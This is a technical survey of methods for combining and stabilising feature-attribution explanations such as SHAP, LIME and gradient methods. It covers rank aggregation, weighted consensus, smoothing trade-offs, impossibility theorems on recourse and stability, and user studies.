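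Sometimes the majorities contradict each other. If three runs give A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each of these rankings has a total of 4 pairwise disagreements with the other two, and every feature has an average rank of 2. Software that still prints a strict order is breaking the tie by some arbitrary rule, such as the order of the columns. The sizes of the attributions might have broken the tie. For example, the attributions (9, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) produce this cycle, but their mean is (4, 2, 2), with A clearly ahead.

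Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large numbers of features. Ten features have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check one by one, but thirty have far too many. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) points out that sorting features by average rank is fast and gives a ranking with at most five times the minimum total disagreement.

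### Size, sign and near-ties

The attributions (5, 0.1, 0) and (2.6, 2.5, 0) give the same ranking, although feature 2 is almost irrelevant in the first and nearly as important as feature 1 in the second. Ranking by absolute size also loses the signs. In (3, −2, 1), feature 2 comes second although it lowered the output.

*Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus (2023)* found similar weaknesses in average ranks and in voting, which counts how often a feature appears among the top few. If the vote covers the top three, a minor feature that ranks third in every run, just behind the important ones, gets as many votes as a feature that ranks first in every run.

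In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) restore some of the lost information. They take a weighted average of each feature's ranks by absolute size, giving more weight to methods that assign the feature a small attribution. They then multiply the result by $1+0.15n$, where $n$ is the number of methods that disagree on the sign. With one dissenting method, an average rank of 2 becomes 2.3 and an average rank of 10 becomes 11.5, so the penalty mostly affects features already low on the list. The weights become infinite if an attribution is exactly zero, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

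They also state that an aggregate can be no more robust than its best component. This was roughly true in their results for the Adult data, but it isn't always true, because opposite changes can cancel in average ranks, as they can in weighted averages. Suppose a small change in the input turns one method's ranking from A > B > C into B > A > C, and another's from B > A > C into A > B > C. Each method's two rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.5, but the average ranks of A, B and C are 1.5, 1.5 and 3 both before and after the change.

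Near-ties make any strict ranking fragile. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings (2024)* ran two SHAP estimators 50 times on each of 30 inputs per dataset. At the 5% significance level, its tests could not confirm even the top feature on more than a quarter of the inputs. Combining the rankings does not remove the problem. In a four-item example from Goibert and colleagues, altering less than 5% of the rankings reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny–Young result.

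A consensus ranking can allow ties. One method starts with a strict consensus ranking and merges items that the input rankings hardly distinguish, which made the result more robust in experiments. If 52 of 100 runs rank income above debt and 48 do the opposite, "income and debt tied, then age" is a better summary than a strict order.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give an argument for ties that applies to retrained models. If two equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no single strict ranking can be faithful to both. One can explain each model separately and accept that the order changes, or report a tie. Their results concern feature importance across a whole dataset, so they don't directly cover single predictions.

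Caraker and colleagues average the importances over $M$ models and treat two features as tied if the mean difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. If the mean difference is 0.02 and its standard deviation between models is 0.1, the difference is 1 standard error with 25 models, so the features are tied. With 100 models it is 2 standard errors, so one feature ranks above the other. A tie may therefore mean that the features are equally important or only that there are too few models. They also recommend at least 25 models to bring the rate of reversals below 1%, but whether that is enough depends on the size of the difference. In this example, assuming normal errors, the average of 25 models would still give the wrong order 16% of the time. Their formula for the number of models, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, gives 68 here, and its constant corresponds to a 5% chance of a wrong order.

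### Dividing by the disagreement

One can shrink the attributions that the methods disagree on instead of discarding the sizes. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale all attributions to the same total and divide each feature's mean by $\sigma+\epsilon$, its standard deviation across methods plus a constant. A very small $\epsilon$ led to the reversed ranking when one method gave two features attributions of 0.5 and 0.9 and the other gave them 0.5 and 0.7. But Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the average $\sigma$. If these two features were the whole dataset, $\epsilon$ would be 0.5, and the formula would give 1 and 1.33, in the right order.

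But with such a large constant, the disagreement hardly matters. A feature with three times the average disagreement has a denominator of 13 average standard deviations, compared with 11 for a typical feature, so the penalty is only 15%. This probably explains why the rule and the plain mean scored almost the same on ImageNet. The scores below measure how quickly a network's output falls as the most relevant parts of an image are removed, and higher is better.

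| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

Rieger and Hansen also attacked the explanations by slightly changing 100 images so that each one's explanation would resemble that of another image. The attacker knew which methods went into the average. The attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.54 for the mean of three methods, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for individual methods. Rieger and Hansen did not attack the disagreement rule because it is awkward to optimise against. The experiment therefore supports averaging but does not show whether scaling by disagreement protects against manipulation.

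### Weighting rankings by several criteria

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine rankings from SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which looks for simple conditions that are enough to fix a prediction. For each input, they score the three explanations on complexity, faithfulness and stability. A decision procedure called TOPSIS then turns the scores into weights. It measures how far each explanation is from the best and from the worst value on every criterion, and the weight is

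$$\frac{\text{distance from worst}}{\text{distance from best}+\text{distance from worst}}.$$

An explanation at a distance of 0.1 from the best and 0.3 from the worst gets 0.75. Finally, each feature receives the weighted sum of its inverse squared ranks, so first place is worth 1, second place 1/4 and third place 1/9. With equal weights, the five runs from the earlier example would give A 3.22 points, B 2.75 and C 0.83. A still ranks first because first places count heavily on this scale.

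They tested the method with random forests on five datasets, using ten inputs from each (five for student depression). For every input, they ranked the combined explanation and its three components from 1 (best) to 4. The table shows the average ranks with TOPSIS.

| Dataset | Stability, combined | Stability, SHAP | Faithfulness, combined | Faithfulness, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
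| Taiwan credit | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Breast cancer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Student depression | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

SHAP alone was more stable than its combination with LIME and Anchor on all five datasets, and the significance tests imply a real difference on four. Neither was significantly more faithful. Stability here means that the ranking stays similar when the explainer receives a noisy copy of the training data, so the test covers changes in the reference data but not in the input. These results are a reason not to add LIME and Anchor for a user who already has SHAP and wants steadier explanations.

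The combined explanation did much better than SHAP on complexity, but the complexity score has a flaw. For ranks $R_1,\dots,R_d$ it is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{R_i}\Big)\,\log(d+1)\,\big(1+0.5\,\text{std}(R)\big).$$

Every strict ranking of $d$ features contains the numbers 1 to $d$, so all strict rankings have the same complexity score, and only ties can change it. This also undermines the conclusion that inverse squared ranks work better than a Condorcet rule, which compares features pair by pair. The combined explanation's average position on complexity was 1.0 to 1.8 with inverse squared ranks and 3.8 to 4.0 with Condorcet, but their average positions on stability differed by at most 0.2.

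### WISCA

Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, keep the sizes and give more weight to confident predictions. WISCA stands for Weighted Scaled Consensus Attributions. It rescales each method's attributions so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. For methods that explain single predictions, it then averages over all $N$ rows of the dataset:

$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^N \phi'_s(j)\,\big[1-4p_s(1-p_s)\big],$$

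where $\phi'_s(j)$ is the rescaled attribution of feature $j$ in row $s$ and $p_s$ is the predicted probability. A probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, 0.6 gets 0.04, 0.9 gets 0.64 and 0.99 gets 0.96. For numerical outcomes, the weight falls with the prediction error instead. The result describes the model's behaviour over the dataset and can't tell an applicant why the model rejected her. Borderline applicants barely count in it, and a confident mistake counts almost fully.

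Banegas-Luna and colleagues generated six datasets from known formulas, each with three or four relevant features and between 6 and 72 irrelevant ones. They trained six types of model and combined up to six explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. Their score is highest when all the relevant features rank above the irrelevant ones. WISCA achieved this for every model on four of the six datasets. Voting did so on three, which were both datasets with two classes and one of the two with more. On the two regression datasets, only WISCA did so. Geometric means did badly because a single zero makes the product zero. Average ranks did worse when a method gave many features exactly zero, since the order among those features is then arbitrary.

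These results are less general than they look. The features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and with the published formulas some of the intended classes can't occur. One dataset has only two of its three planned classes, and about 95% of its rows fall into one of them. Another has three classes instead of six. A method also scores higher for finding the features that generated the data, whether or not the model uses them. Banegas-Luna and colleagues report that WISCA closely matches the best individual method, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which method is best. They do not measure how much WISCA's list changes between runs or similar inputs.

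WISCA's rescaling is unsuitable for signed attributions. It turns (−0.8, 0, 0.2) into (0, 0.8, 1), so the most influential feature gets 0 and an irrelevant one gets 0.8. The experiments may have used a different rescaling, because the paper describes a "very negative" combined attribution in a bike-rental model, and the published formula cannot produce negative values. This step is worth checking first when adopting WISCA.

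### Matching the rule to the use

The mean is the natural choice for a numerical breakdown of one prediction, provided that all candidates use the same value function and reference data. The mean and the geometric median preserve completeness, but feature-wise medians, rankings, disagreement scaling and WISCA do not. Multiplying their results by a constant to restore the total would only hide this.

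A list of reasons for a rejection doesn't need attributions that add up, but it does need their signs, to show which features counted against the applicant. If all candidates are SHAP runs, it is best to average the signed attributions first, keep the features that counted against the applicant, and rank those, with ties when the runs don't establish a clear order. Combining rankings makes sense when the candidates come from methods without a common scale. Kemeny–Young then suits a user who wants the order favored by the majority of methods, and average ranks suit one who prefers features that no method ranks low.

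If one candidate may be corrupted, for example by a software fault, a median is safer than a mean. The median of three candidates tolerates one bad candidate, and the median of five tolerates two. This protection fails if the fault affects most candidates, as an error in shared reference data would. It also fails against someone who can alter the model itself, because such attacks carried over to all the explanation methods considered in earlier work cited by Rieger and Hansen.

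## Whether a more stable explanation is also a better one

An explanation that gives every input the same attribution has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but it contains no information about the input. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own sensitivity score. They add that if the model reacts strongly to small changes in the input, a faithful explanation has to change too. But they show that when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the explanation must have high infidelity at some nearby input. Lower sensitivity can therefore make an explanation better or worse, depending on where the variation comes from.

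Suppose two similar applicants have exact attributions of 2 and 4 for income, and the explainer adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. If the first applicant's explanation gives weight $w$ to the second applicant's attribution, its mean squared error is

$$4w^2+\sigma^2\big[(1-w)^2+w^2\big],$$

which is lowest at $w=\sigma^2/(4+2\sigma^2)$. Without random error, the best weight is zero and any smoothing does harm. With $\sigma=0.5$, the best weight is about 0.06, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. A second run for the first applicant would lower it to 0.125. Equal weights would raise it to 1.125.

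### When smoothing improves both scores

Yeh and colleagues prove two results about smoothed explanations, which average the attributions $\phi(z)$ around an input $x$ with weights $k(x,z)$. The first is that the smoothed explanation's maximum sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the original explanation's maximum sensitivities around $x$. This holds if the weights keep their shape when the input moves, as a Gaussian kernel's do. AVA's weights change shape, so the result doesn't rule out the jumps in its explanations.

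The second result concerns infidelity. For a change $I$ to the input, let $e(z,I)$ be the error we make if we use the attribution at $z$ to predict the drop in output at $x$. Two ratios matter:

- $C_1$ is the mean squared difference between the model's drops at $z$ and at $x$, divided by the mean of $e^2$. It is small if the model varies much less than the explanation.
- $C_2$ is the squared average of $e$ over the neighbours, divided by the mean of $e^2$. It is small if the neighbours' errors cancel.

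Each is the largest such ratio over all inputs. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the weighted average infidelity around $x$. Smoothing is sure to help if this factor is below 1 and the average infidelity around $x$ is close to the infidelity at $x$.

The theorem requires $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, but this limit is too high. The denominator of the theorem's factor is zero at $C_1=0.25$ and negative above it, and infidelity can't be negative. The triangle inequality gives a better factor, $C_2/(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is valid for every $C_1$ below 1.

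Yeh and colleagues smoothed several gradient-based explanations of images. Each table cell gives maximum sensitivity, then infidelity. "Square removal" is the explanation they computed to minimise infidelity when random square patches are missing.

| Explanation | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
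| Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.35 / 1.20 | 0.93 / 5.78 | – |
| Square removal | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

Smoothing improved both scores, or improved one and left the other unchanged. Neural network gradients are noisy, which is the case the theorem describes. Exact Shapley values have no such noise, and the experiments did not test smoothed SHAP. The last row also shows a trade-off, since the explanation with by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet has the highest sensitivity.

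### When stability costs faithfulness

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) optimises explanations directly for faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity, and lets the user choose how to balance these properties when they conflict. Because robustness depends on the differences between explanations, the method has to optimise the explanations of many inputs together.

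A version with squared differences is easy to solve for the two applicants. We minimise the sum of squared distances from the exact attributions, 2 and 4, plus $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the two explanations. The explanations then differ by $2/(1+2\lambda)$. They are 2.5 and 3.5 when $\lambda=0.5$, 2.8 and 3.2 when $\lambda=2$, and both approach 3 as $\lambda$ grows. Because the starting values were correct, every gain in stability makes the explanations less accurate, but the user can see by how much.

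The evidence from other work is mixed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites findings that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and contrasts them with the result of Yeh and colleagues. It also describes adversarial retraining, which trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its inputs, as a way to improve both the faithfulness and the stability of gradient explanations. Because this method changes the model, the explanation does not need to be smoothed.

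*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, a stabilising procedure. On two image explainers, MeTFA slightly worsened the usual faithfulness scores, which track the model's output as pixels are added or removed in order of importance. On new "robust" versions of these scores, it did much better than the original explanations. The paper introduces both MeTFA and the robust scores, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first.

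### Better scores for a worse attribution

An attribution with lower infidelity isn't necessarily closer to the Shapley value. For the model $2x_1+3x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the exact attribution is (3.5, 1.5), and AVA with two neighbours gave (4.167, 1.5). If we again remove feature 1, feature 2 or both, with equal probability, the output drops by 5, 3 and 5, while AVA predicts 4.167, 1.5 and 5.667.

| | Exact Shapley value | AVA |
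|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Complexity | 0.611 | 0.578 |
| Average distance from the two neighbours' attributions | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| Completeness gap | 0 | 0.667 |

AVA scores better on faithfulness, simplicity and stability, but it gives feature 1 the wrong attribution and its attributions don't sum to 5. AVA gets a better infidelity score because the Shapley value underestimates the effect of removing feature 1 alone, so raising its attribution a little improves the score.

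The result also depends on which removals we count. The exact attribution scores better than AVA when both features are missing in more than 64% of the draws. With only the nearer neighbour, AVA gives (2.75, 0.75) and its infidelity under equal weights is 4.13, so its advantage with two neighbours is luck. The smoothing theorem doesn't explain this advantage either. If we measure each neighbour's drops by setting its own features to 0, $C_1$ is 1.35 at this input, which is too large for both forms of the bound.

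### The conflict with simplicity

Averaging tends to make explanations more complex because the average includes every feature that any candidate includes. For example, the mean of (−1, 0) and (0, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum complexity for two features. Bhatt and colleagues propose two algorithms, a gradient-descent method and region shrinking, that combine candidates without raising complexity.

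The gradient-descent method starts from each candidate and moves one feature at a time towards the mean, as long as complexity falls. It also starts from the mean and moves towards each candidate in the same way, then keeps the simplest point it finds. The result can't be more complex than the simplest candidate, because the candidates are among the starting points. But moving features separately can break completeness even if all candidates satisfy it.

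In the example, the method stays at (−1, 0) when it starts there, because moving towards the mean never lowers complexity. When it starts at the mean and moves towards (0, 1), it shrinks the first attribution until it reaches (0, 0.5). Both end points have zero complexity because each gives one of the two features an attribution of zero, so the method keeps the explanation simple by discarding what one candidate contributed.

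Region shrinking looks for the simplest mixture of each pair of candidates. Bhatt and colleagues call this search convex optimisation, but entropy is not convex here. A mixture can be simpler than both candidates only if an attribution changes sign between them, so it is enough to check the two candidates and the points between them where an attribution crosses zero. With $d$ features, there are at most $d$ such points.

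The only test is one handwritten digit, a 4. The last column converts complexity into the equivalent number of equally important pixels.

| Explanation | Complexity | Equivalent pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method (DeepLIFT) | 3.688 | 40 |
| Convex combination | 3.685 | 40 |
| Gradient-descent method | 3.575 | 36 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 | 25 |

One image can't establish how well the methods work in general, and the test did not measure faithfulness or sensitivity. Both algorithms choose a new mixture for each input, so a small change in the input could lead them to choose a different mixture and abruptly change the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues leave open how to lower sensitivity and complexity at the same time.

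### Attributions cannot reveal what a change would do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, with any complete and linear attribution method, a positive attribution for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Baseline SHAP, marginal SHAP and integrated gradients are all complete and linear.

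The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition, but a class containing only linear models does not.

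Two models with one feature illustrate the proof. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

- Model A is $f(x)=x$.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, and from there follows $2-x$ downwards.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both. But increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart. A rule based only on the attribution must treat both models alike, so its worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

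Averaging does not remove the problem. Averaging over repeated runs or multiple reference points still gives a complete and linear attribution, and averaging over retrained models gives such an attribution for the averaged model. Averages over similar inputs usually aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, but they can fail in the same way. The attribution averaged over the neighbours 0.9 and 1.1 is again 1 for both models. The separate attributions would have answered the user's question, because they are 0.9 and 1.1 for A but 1.1 and 0.9 for B.

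The theorem concerns different models with the same attribution, a problem that would remain even if all methods agreed. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that disagreement among methods is unavoidable.

The failure also occurs outside specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, where $a$ has a standard normal distribution, and state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of them. This claim needs a condition they omit, such as a reference distribution with mean zero. With $n=2$ and reference points −0.9 and 0.9, the signs differ for 31% of models. With the single reference point 0.866, which meets their stated conditions, the signs differ for only about 1%.

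A further experiment used eight real datasets, with ten retrained neural networks for each and twenty inputs per network. It measured a feature's true effect by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network on the changed inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction to change a feature and whether the output reacted to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all of these methods were about as good as guessing.

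They propose running the model directly on the changed inputs. If an applicant wants to know whether paying off a loan would help, the lender can change that feature and recompute the score. An attribution can still show how the prediction differs from the reference, which is what completeness was designed for.

### Useful advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show a more direct conflict between stability and recourse. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points the user towards a change that would achieve the desired decision, and robust if small changes in the input cause only small changes in the attribution. They prove that, in general, no attribution method can have both properties, and give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

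Suppose, for example, that a model accepts anyone with $x\ge1$ or $x\le-1$, and people can change $x$ by at most 1. Someone at 0.3 can be accepted only by moving up, so the attribution must be positive. Someone at −0.3 can be accepted only by moving down, so it must be negative. If the attribution changes continuously, it has to be zero at 0. But a person at 0 can be accepted by moving either way, and an attribution of zero doesn't indicate either direction.

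Smoothing causes this failure. If the attributions are 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, their average over a symmetric neighbourhood of 0 is zero. AVA can avoid a zero there because it can be discontinuous, but then it isn't robust. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions, which in this case would contain both directions. They also identify classes of functions for which continuous attributions can provide recourse, so robustness and recourse don't conflict for every model.

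A third impossibility result concerns feature rankings when models are retrained. Caraker and colleagues, whose argument for ties came up earlier, also work out which combinations of stability, faithfulness and completeness are possible when features are correlated. Completeness means that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair. They find exactly two families of solutions, one of which averages over several models. They claim that no alternative within this family improves on their averaging method, DASH, in one respect without being worse in another. A proof checker has verified 305 theorems, which rest on 16 axioms, although the basic impossibility result needs none of the axioms. This check confirms the derivations but not whether the axioms describe real models.

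### What people do with the explanations

Good scores would matter more if they predicted how well people understand the model. In a small experiment by Yeh and colleagues, 16 people saw pictures of birds and frogs with captions and had to judge whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Each type of explanation received 32 answers.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
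| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Smoothing reduced infidelity by about a third but led to only one more correct answer, and people still did no better than chance. The best explanation had the advantage of matching exactly the question that people were asked. It minimised infidelity for removing the left or the right half of the image, and one half contained the picture and the other the caption.

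Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a much larger test with eight kinds of Shapley value. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants decided whether a case was risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. As a control, some cases appeared in the same interface without an explanation. The analysis accounted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

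The table starts with the most stable kind of explanation. Stability ranks run from 1 (most stable) to 8 and are averaged over datasets and models. In the other columns, a value above 1 means higher odds of a clear rating, more confidence or a correct decision. The odds for clarity are compared with the average, and those for confidence and accuracy are compared with giving no explanation.

| How unknown features get their values | Sensitivity rank | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
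|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across each feature's range | 2.81 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Each feature separately from the data | 3.51 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 3.66 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Baseline of zeros | 4.10 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Conditional | 4.73 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Baseline of means | 5.21 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Counterfactual inputs | 5.21 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Data rows with selected model outputs | 6.77 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

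No kind of Shapley value reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence considerably. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without deciding any better. Participants rated the most stable kind as more confusing than average, so stability was a poor indicator of clarity. The case-by-case analysis found no positive association between the standard scores and either clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

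The study compares different definitions and contains no combined explanations. Participants who see one explanation for each case also can't tell whether a second run would have given a different one. The benefit of stability may appear only when the same applicant asks twice or when two similar applicants compare their letters, and the experiment covered neither situation.

### Stability depends on the model and the method

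A stable explanation can also give a misleading impression of the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. They mapped the important regions before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the two maps overlapped. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

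| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by one attribution method and DenseNet201 by the other, although all three networks separate the classes almost equally well. ResNet50V2 is the least stable by both methods, so the phrase "complete architectural reversal" in a figure caption is too strong. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability must name the attribution method or hold for several. They recommend choosing networks whose stability depends little on the method, instead of combining methods afterwards.

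The two methods are closely related and neither is a Shapley method. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so some change in the maps may be justified. The conclusion is still plausible for SHAP, because the bounds on exact Shapley values discussed earlier depend on both the model's Lipschitz constant and the rule for replacing unknown features.

### The case for leaving disagreement visible

Attribution methods can disagree because of how the model behaves, but averaging their results treats the disagreement as error. In the example model at (1, 1), adding each feature to the baseline on its own gives (2, 0), and removing each from the full input gives (5, 3). The two results differ by 3 for each feature, which is the size of the interaction. Their mean is (3.5, 1.5), the Shapley value. Users can tell that the features interact if they see both results, but not if they see only the mean.

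Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between methods to two sources: how they treat interactions, and how they treat dependence between features. They divide the inputs into regions where these effects are small, so that the methods agree without any averaging. One of their models is

$$f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4,$$

where $X_1$ averages zero and $X_2$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. For an input with $X_1=X_2=1$, the effect of $X_1$ is 0 if a method ignores interactions, 1.5 by the Shapley value and 3 if a method counts the interaction in full. Among inputs with $X_2=1$, the model contains $3X_1$ and no interaction, so all three methods give 3.

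The drawback of this agreement is that the explanation compares the input only with others in its region, which suits only users who want that comparison. Every input in the region has $X_2=1$, so that feature gets an attribution of 0. If the regions split a continuous feature, the explanation can also change abruptly at the boundary, much as AVA's does when a neighbour changes.

There are still two good arguments for combining explanations. First, some disagreement is noise, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend averaging because many gradient-based explanations fit noise. Second, people who receive conflicting explanations need some way to decide. A survey of practitioners cited by Elangovan and Ting found that 84% encounter such conflicts and that there is no standard way to resolve them. A documented rule for combining explanations is easier to check than an analyst's choice of whichever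 one looks best.

Running the explainer for longer helps to show whether two explanations differ because of noise. If they move closer together as it samples more subsets or reference rows, the difference was at least partly noise, and averaging is appropriate. If the difference settles at a nonzero value, the explanations were computed for different questions or different models, and the user should see both or choose one for a stated reason.

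### Checking a combined explanation

Anyone who wants to replace a single attribution with a combined one can test the combined one in four steps. The first three use the real model, and the last uses a case where the answer is known.

1. **Compare the scores before and after.** Measure sensitivity, infidelity and complexity with the same neighbours, removals and scaling for both versions. Refit any input-dependent weights at every neighbouring input, and include a repeat run on the unchanged input. If infidelity rises while sensitivity falls, the explanation may be on its way to becoming constant.

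2. **Compute the completeness gap.** For AVA in the example it is 13% of the required total. A large gap is a reason to use fewer neighbours or return to the exact attribution, not to rescale the result.

3. **Look at the spread of the candidates.** The two neighbours in the example give feature 1 attributions of 2.75 and 7, so an average of 4.167 represents neither of them well. For each feature, record the range and how many candidates disagree with the sign of the average. Report the range next to the result if it is wide, together with the value function and reference data.

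4. **Test the procedure on known attributions.** The example model is suitable because a simple formula gives its Shapley values at every input. Add a feature that the model ignores, and draw the inputs from data with realistic correlations. Then measure the distance between the combined attribution and the correct one. At (1, 1), a single random ordering is off by 2.12, AVA with exact neighbours by 0.67, and an average of sixteen orderings typically by 0.53.

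The last step should always include plain averaging over repeated runs, using the same amount of computation. A more elaborate method that doesn't outperform averaging on known attributions has no clear advantage. An artificial model may be simpler than the real one, so the test should be repeated on the real model where possible. If the real model has few features, evaluating every subset gives the exact Shapley values for the chosen baseline or reference sample. If the explanation will also serve as advice, the suggested change should be tested on the model before anyone acts on it.
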